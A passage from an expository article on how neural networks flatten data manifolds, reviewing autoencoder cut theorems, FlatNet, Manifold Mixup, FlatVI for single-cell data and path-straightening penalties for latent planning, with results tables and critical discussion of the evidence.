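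Ren and Lim describe this evidence as correlational and do not claim that the classes are linked in the full pixel space. Squeezing 3,072 dimensions into three can easily create links. Deer and dogs are also harder to tell apart than frogs and ships, which leaves more room for any better activation function to show an advantage. The theorem may matter more inside a network, where some layers are much narrower than the input. They give the small projections inside attention heads as an example.

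Extra dimensions remove links and knots but not loops. After one ring has moved to a different height, each ring still has an empty centre. A network with thousands of units per layer can therefore separate almost any classes, but it cannot make a single loop convex without cutting it or merging some of its points.

### Reconstructing all but a small set

Autoencoders often work well with very short codes, even for data that no homeomorphism could map into so few dimensions. Kvalheim and Sontag (2024), in *Why should autoencoders work?*, explain this by allowing the autoencoder to fail on a small part of the data. Suppose the data consist of finitely many smooth, compact manifolds, each of dimension *k* or less, and the code has *k* numbers. Then there is an exceptional set, as small as desired, outside which some encoder and decoder can reconstruct the data to any chosen accuracy. This set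 can be chosen to contain no training examples, and removing it leaves each manifold connected.

For the loop of cup pictures, the exceptional set is a short arc around the cut. For the surface of a doughnut, it is a thin strip along two circles, and cutting along the circles opens the surface into a rectangle. Any connected manifold without an edge can be spread over the inside of a solid ball after one removes a set of zero length, area or volume. This supports much of the unfolding view, since even a sphere can become flat and convex if the network may cut it.

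The failure inside the exceptional set is unavoidable. Kvalheim and Sontag prove that if a manifold has no edge and the code has only as many numbers as the manifold has dimensions, the largest reconstruction error is at least the manifold's reach. The reach is the largest distance *r* such that every point closer than *r* to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. For a circle of radius 1, the reach is 1, because the centre is equally close to every point on the circle. So the reconstruction of at least one point on the circle is always at least 1 unit from the original point. A decoder that returns the centre for every code has an error of exactly 1 everywhere, so the bound cannot be improved for a circle.

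The less sharply a network can change its output, the larger the cut must be. Suppose an autoencoder with a one-number code reconstructs the circle perfectly except on an arc of 1 degree. The encoder is continuous, so as the input crosses this arc, the code must pass back through all the codes for the other 359 degrees. The output therefore travels 359 degrees while the input moves by 1, so the network stretches distances there by a factor of at least 359 on average.

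An autoencoder trained to compress two linked rings to a single number cut each ring open at one place, and its reconstruction errors were small except near the two cuts. In another run, the well-reconstructed part of a ring was split into separate pieces, so the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the solution it proves possible.

The average error can be close to zero despite the cut, so an ordinary test score may not reveal it. The cut can still matter in applications that look for unusual inputs. Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, studied autoencoders that flag particle-physics events as anomalies when the events are poorly reconstructed. If the data have a loop or a similar feature, some ordinary events will always look anomalous.

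Kvalheim and Sontag point out that one can interpolate between any two well-reconstructed examples without leaving the data, because the remaining data stay connected. But the path may be much longer than necessary. With the cut at 0 degrees, the path from the view at 350 degrees to the view at 10 passes through 340 degrees of other views instead of 20. For two views chosen at random, the shorter way round crosses the cut a quarter of the time. When it does, the midpoint of their codes decodes to the view directly opposite the correct midpoint.

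Each of these midpoints looks plausible, and encoding the decoded picture gives back the same code. The cut loop therefore passes the re-encoding test proposed earlier for interpolation, because its codes fill a convex interval. To find the cut, one would have to look for pairs of nearly identical inputs whose codes are far apart.

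## What happens when networks are built or trained to flatten

Researchers trained most of the networks discussed so far for other purposes, such as classifying photographs, and then looked for flatness in them. They can also impose flatness to test whether it helps, even if ordinary training doesn't produce it. Such methods have improved classification, interpolation and planning, but they flatten different things, and some of the gains have other explanations.

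### FlatNet

Psenka and colleagues built an autoencoder called FlatNet directly from the geometry of the data, without training all its layers together by gradient descent. Each layer flattens one patch of the manifold:

1. Pick a data point at random.
2. Fit a tangent plane and a quadratic surface to its neighbours, using the fewest dimensions that describe them accurately and the largest patch on which the fit holds.
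3. Move the patch onto a plane parallel to the tangent plane, through the average of the patch.
4. Store the quadratic surface, so that the decoder can restore the curvature.
5. Repeat on the result until the data are flat.

To avoid tearing the manifold at the edge of the patch, each layer blends the flattened position of a point with its old one:

$$\phi(x) = \psi(x)\,P(x) + (1 - \psi(x))\,x, \qquad \psi(x) = e^{-\lambda \lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2}$$

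Here *P* moves a point onto the plane, and the weight ψ falls from 1 at the chosen point $x_0$ towards 0 far away. FlatNet often scales ψ down slightly to avoid sharp creases. The decoder undoes the layers in reverse order.

On a circle of radius 1, for example, a point 10 degrees from $x_0$ is 0.174 along the tangent line and 0.015 away from it. Flattening removes the 0.015, and the decoder recovers it as half the square of 0.174. At 45 degrees the true distance from the line is 0.29, but the same formula gives 0.25, so the patches have to be small.

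Psenka and colleagues tested FlatNet on images of a single handwritten 7, rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted up or down by up to seven pixels. FlatNet found two dimensions of variation in the images and mapped them to a smoothly distorted grid of rotations and shifts. On artificial manifolds of 5 to 20 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space, it reconstructed the data more accurately than one type of VAE. On ordinary MNIST digits, its reconstructions looked more like typical digits than like the originals, so some detail was lost.

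The comparison with VAEs can't show that flatness caused the better results, because FlatNet differs from a VAE in almost every other respect. In the low-dimensional tests, the VAEs were also trained on only 50 points, which is very few for a neural network.

FlatNet fails on a closed circle, as any continuous autoencoder with a convex code must. It also fails on the "Swiss roll", a rolled-up sheet, even though unrolling a sheet is the standard picture of unfolding. Moving a patch towards its average pushes one layer of the roll into the next, so FlatNet stops almost immediately. It succeeded after Psenka and colleagues added a fourth coordinate to the data, the squared distance from the roll's axis, which bent the sheet into an extra dimension. A similar coordinate separated the two concentric circles in the first section.

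FlatNet's running time grows only in proportion to the number of examples and the number of pixels. But Psenka and colleagues note that the number of examples needed to learn a manifold generally grows exponentially with its intrinsic dimension. Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension is 43, and at that dimension the quadratic fit alone would need at least 946 close neighbours. Small errors also build up from layer to layer.

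### Manifold Mixup

Manifold Mixup is a training method for classifiers that uses weighted averages of hidden representations. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, pick a layer *k* at random for each batch of training examples. They compute the representations of two examples at that layer, average them, and run the average through the rest of the network. The labels get the same weights, so a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog should produce the answer "70% cat, 30% dog". If $g_k$ is the network up to layer *k* and $f_k$ is the rest, training minimizes the average of

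$$\ell\big(f_k(\lambda g_k(x) + (1-\lambda) g_k(x')),\ \lambda y + (1-\lambda) y'\big)$$

where ℓ measures the error and λ is a random weight between 0 and 1. Ordinary mixup, which they call input mixup, is the special case in which the only layer mixed is the input.

The table gives error rates on new pictures for residual networks of 18 and 34 layers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are versions of CIFAR with 10 and 100 classes.

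| Data and network | No mixing | Input mixup | Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 4.83% | 3.82% | 2.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 34 layers | 4.64% | 2.88% | 2.54% |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 24.01% | 22.11% | 20.34% |
| CIFAR-100, 34 layers | 23.55% | 20.53% | 18.35% |
| House numbers, 18 layers | 2.89% | 2.76% | 2.27% |

Verma and colleagues say that the method "flattens" each class because mixed points would otherwise get conflicting labels. Suppose two cats have the representations 0 and 2 on a line, and a dog has the representation 4. The point 3 is three quarters of the way from the first cat to the dog, so its label should be 75% dog. But it is also halfway from the second cat to the dog, which makes the label 50% dog. The network can satisfy both labels only by moving the two cats to the same position along the direction that leads to the dog.

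Verma and colleagues use "flattening" to mean that each class varies in fewer directions. Flattening in this sense is different from lowering curvature, and can even raise it. For example, one turn of a helix with radius 1 that rises by 1 unit per radian has a curvature of 0.5. Squashing it along its axis removes one of its three directions of variation and leaves a circle with a curvature of 1.

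Under their theorem, training with *d* classes and a layer of *H* dimensions can reach zero loss while each class still varies freely in *H* − *d* + 1 dimensions. For ten classes, that leaves 3 dimensions in a layer of 12 units and 503 in a layer of 512. A class can have any shape within those dimensions, including a circle, so it is unsurprising that Kaufman and Azencot found hardly any change in curvature with this method.

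The measurements support the narrower claim about directions, although some of the change is overall shrinking. In the first hidden layer of an MNIST network, the spread of a class along its main direction fell by 39%, from 51.7 to 31.7, and its total spread in all other directions fell by 48%, from 78.7 to 41.0. Input mixup reduced these figures only to 33.5 and 66.9. The evidence was clearer in a network with a narrow layer of 30 units. There, the main spread hardly changed, from 14.7 to 14.4, but the spread in most other directions became much smaller.

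### Whether the reduced directions improve accuracy

Three experiments by Verma and colleagues help separate this effect from the benefit of mixing in general. They compared regularizers (methods that limit overfitting) on a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The error was 4.96% with no regularizer, 5.09% with dropout, 4.25% with input mixup and 3.77% with Manifold Mixup. Input mixup therefore reduced the error by about 60% as much as Manifold Mixup did, even though it had no consistent effect on the number of directions in their other tests.

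They also stopped the training signal from passing back through the mixed layer, so that mixing could not reshape the representations it averaged. With the signal blocked, the 18-layer network's error on CIFAR-10 was 4.33%, compared with 2.95% for the full method and 4.83% without mixing. Most of the gain therefore depends on training the earlier layers through the mixture. This fits the flattening explanation, but blocking the signal also gives the earlier layers less training.

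The results of mixing at different layers count against that explanation. On CIFAR-10, mixing only the input raised accuracy from 95.3% to 96.7%, but mixing only after the second block of layers gave 95.2%. Mixing at the input and after both blocks gave 97.2%. On MNIST, mixing at a later layer reduced the number of directions more than mixing at an early one. If fewer directions were enough to improve accuracy, mixing only at the later layer should have helped on CIFAR-10. The two results come from different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

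Verma and colleagues also tested an ideal case in which they knew the true factors behind each picture. They trained a classifier to distinguish 1s from 7s using steeply rotated digits, then tested it on nearly upright ones. Its accuracy was 63% without mixing, 66% when it trained on pictures made by averaging pixels, and 99% when it trained on pictures made by averaging factors such as the angle. Flat coordinates can therefore be very useful for interpolation when they are already known. The experiment doesn't show that Manifold Mixup finds them, and Verma and colleagues make no such claim.

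### Flat latent spaces for developing cells

Measuring which genes a cell is using usually destroys the cell, so biologists often have to use snapshots to infer how cells develop. Many methods match cells from one time to the next along straight lines in the latent space of a VAE. As Hauberg's swirl showed, such lines may not correspond to anything natural.

Palma, Rybakov and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation*, add a penalty that makes straight lines more meaningful. Their method, FlatVI, uses the pullback metric *M(z)*, which describes how much a small step from the code *z* changes the decoder's output. The penalty is the average of

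$$\lVert M(z) - \alpha I \rVert_F^2$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and α is a scale that the model learns. The decoder outputs a probability distribution over the count for each gene, so the metric measures how easily one could tell two nearby distributions apart.

If the penalty is zero everywhere, a latent step of a given length changes the output by the same amount at every point and in every direction, so straight latent lines are shortest paths on the decoded manifold. The quarter-circle model described earlier that stores the angle has zero penalty, but the one that stores the square of the angle is penalized because the same step changes the angle more near 0 degrees than near 90.

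The penalty removes intrinsic curvature from the decoded manifold, but the manifold can still be rolled up in the space of gene counts. If the real data have intrinsic curvature, as a sphere does, the decoder can lower the penalty only by distorting them. Palma and colleagues also assume that exactly one shortest path joins any two cells, but they acknowledge that this may not hold for cyclic processes such as cell division.

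They tested FlatVI by leaving out one time point, predicting the cells at that time from earlier ones, and measuring the distance between the predicted and real populations, where lower is better. The table compares FlatVI with the same VAE without the penalty and with GAE, an autoencoder trained to match latent distances to distances along the data manifold.

| Data and space | GAE | VAE, no penalty | FlatVI |
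|---|---|---|---|
| Human embryonic cells, latent | 2.16 | 2.07 | 1.54 |
| Human embryonic cells, decoded | 70.29 | 43.36 | 41.99 |
| Reprogrammed mouse cells, latent | 2.49 | 2.07 | 1.64 |
| Reprogrammed mouse cells, decoded | 106.83 | 103.29 | 97.12 |

FlatVI improves on the unpenalized VAE by 21 to 26% in latent space but only 3 to 6% after decoding. The decoded figures are the fairer comparison, because a model can lower its latent distances just by placing its codes closer together. In a third dataset, on the developing pancreas, an analysis based on FlatVI's codes found all six known final cell types, compared with five for the unpenalized VAE and four for GAE.

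Because the plain VAE has the same design, these differences come from the penalty, but the penalty might help for reasons other than flatness. A control that made the decoder smoother without making its metric uniform could test this. On simulated cells, Palma and colleagues measured how often a cell's three nearest neighbours were the same by straight-line distance and by shortest-path distance. The overlap was 0.66 without the penalty, and 0.63, 0.77, 0.67, 0.72 and 0.80 as they made the penalty stronger. The strongest penalty gave the highest overlap, but the uneven increase suggests that the penalty's strength only loosely controls how flat the model becomes.

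### Straighter paths for planning

World models provide a more practical test of imposed straightness, because researchers can count how often plans succeed. Planners usually search for actions whose predicted outcome is close to the goal in latent space. This can fail if the path to the goal is curved. Suppose the path follows a circle of radius 1 from 0 to 270 degrees. The start is 1.41 from the goal, but the point a third of the way along is 2 from it. A planner that tries to reduce the distance would have to increase it first.

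Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, add a penalty on turning to the usual prediction error:

$$\lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the turning angle between successive steps. In maze tasks, the straight-line distance to the goal then closely matched the smallest number of moves needed to reach it, although the model had learned only from inefficient routes.

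They also prove that straightness can make the search itself easier. A planner using gradient descent adjusts its actions step by step to lower the distance to the goal. It makes slow progress if the distance changes much faster in some directions than in others, as in a long, narrow valley. Suppose each latent state is *Az* + *Ba*, where *z* is the last state and *a* is the action. Let ε measure how far *A* is from leaving the state unchanged. For a plan of *K* steps, the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature of the cost is at most

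$$\kappa(B)^2 \left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(K-1)}$$

where κ(*B*) measures how unevenly *B* stretches different actions. If *B* stretches them all equally and the plan has five steps, the limit is about 5 when ε is 0.1 and about 142 when ε is 0.3.

Straight paths are sufficient but not necessary for an easy search in this model. If *A* rotates the whole latent space at every step, the paths curve, but the ratio stays at 1 because a rotation doesn't stretch anything. The argument about distances is therefore the stronger reason to want straight paths.

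The table shows how often plans reached the goal when carried out without corrections. One encoder adds a small trainable network to DINOv2, whose weights stay fixed. The other is a ResNet trained from scratch.

| Task | DINOv2 alone | DINOv2 plus network, no penalty | With penalty | ResNet, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms joined by a door | 53% | 80% | 91% | 1% | 85% |
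| U-shaped maze | 35% | 44% | 94% | 15% | 65% |
| Medium maze | 41% | 72% | 83% | 19% | 81% |
| Push-T | 56% | 70% | 77% | 71% | 71% |

When the planner could revise its plan after every few actions, the penalized DINOv2 model solved every problem in the first two tasks, 99% in the medium maze and 85% in Push-T. Without the penalty, its scores ranged from 79 to 97%.

The largest gains in the table are partly due to baselines that trained poorly. The encoders with these gains degraded severely without the penalty, so Wang and colleagues trained the unpenalized ones at a tenth of the learning rate, and the ResNet still nearly always failed in the two rooms. The penalty may have helped there by keeping training stable. The gains are smaller but more convincing for a version of the ResNet that compresses each frame into a single vector, which used the same learning rate with and without the penalty.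 With the penalty, its success rate rose from 59 to 87% in the two rooms, 58 to 63% in the U-shaped maze, 73 to 79% in the medium maze and 40 to 59% in Push-T.

Wang and colleagues also compared their penalty with two other ways of regularizing a sequence. One penalizes large steps, and the other pulls nearby frames together and pushes distant ones apart. Neither improved planning on Push-T, and strong versions generally made it worse. This is the best evidence that straightness itself matters, not just regularization in general, but it covers only one task and one type of encoder.

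The benefit also depends on the planner. With the DINOv2 model, a slower planner that samples many action sequences and keeps the best ones solved 93% of the medium-maze problems without the penalty and 87% with it. In the U-shaped maze, the penalty raised the same planner's success rate from 75% to 94%. With goals 50 steps away instead of 25 and regular replanning, the penalty raised the ResNet's success rate from 48% to 99% in the medium maze, but only from 29% to 33% on Push-T.

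### Turns that a flat map should keep

Paths on a flat manifold can turn sharply, as in the walks on the word grid. For example, if an agent moves right and then up, a penalty that straightens its path also distorts a flat map of the room.

Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, propose a penalty that keeps such turns. For each pair of steps in a short sequence, it compares the angle $\theta_z$ between the latent steps with the angle $\theta_a$ between the actions:

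$$(\cos\theta_z - \cos\theta_a)^2$$

Two pushes in the same direction should move the representation in the same direction, and two perpendicular pushes should move it in perpendicular directions. Penalizing departures from this also favors a straight path when the same action is repeated.

They added each penalty to LeWorldModel. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, for a planner that uses random sampling (MPPI) and for one that uses gradient descent.

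| Task | Turning penalty, sampling | Action-matching penalty, sampling | Turning penalty, gradient | Action-matching penalty, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | +0.7 | +13.3 | −2.7 | +4.0 |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | +16.0 | +20.0 | +6.0 | +12.0 |
| Two rooms | +5.3 | +5.3 | +24.0 | +29.3 |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | −1.3 | +1.3 | +4.7 | +5.3 |

Success rates often varied by five points or more between runs, so the small differences mean little. The turning penalty clearly helped in the two rooms and with the cube. On Push-T, it had almost no effect or was slightly harmful with all five planners Fu and Ning tried. They point out that LeWorldModel's paths on this task were already so straight that the penalty could straighten them only a little more. The action-matching penalty still improved all five results on Push-T, so the model could improve in ways other than straightening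 its paths.

Neither penalty helped consistently with the jointed arm. Fu and Ning found that the action alone predicted almost nothing about how the tip of the arm would move, while the action and the arm's current position together predicted the tip's motion almost perfectly. The same action moves the tip in different directions from different positions, so the angle between two actions is a poor predictor of the angle between the resulting movements. On Push-T, by contrast, the action alone predicted the agent's movement almost perfectly.

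Comparisons between models are also mixed on whether straighter paths go with better planning. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) reports straighter paths and better planning than LeWorldModel, without a turning penalty. But in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), LeWorldModel had the straightest paths on a cube task and planned worse than the other models. Training another model to align its representation with the physical state made its paths less straight but improved its planning. LeWorldModel's steps also varied in far fewer directions than the other models' steps, which could explain how a model can have straight paths and still plan poorly. For example, if a representation recorded only the cube's left-right position, its paths would never turn except to reverse, but it would be useless for lifting the cube.
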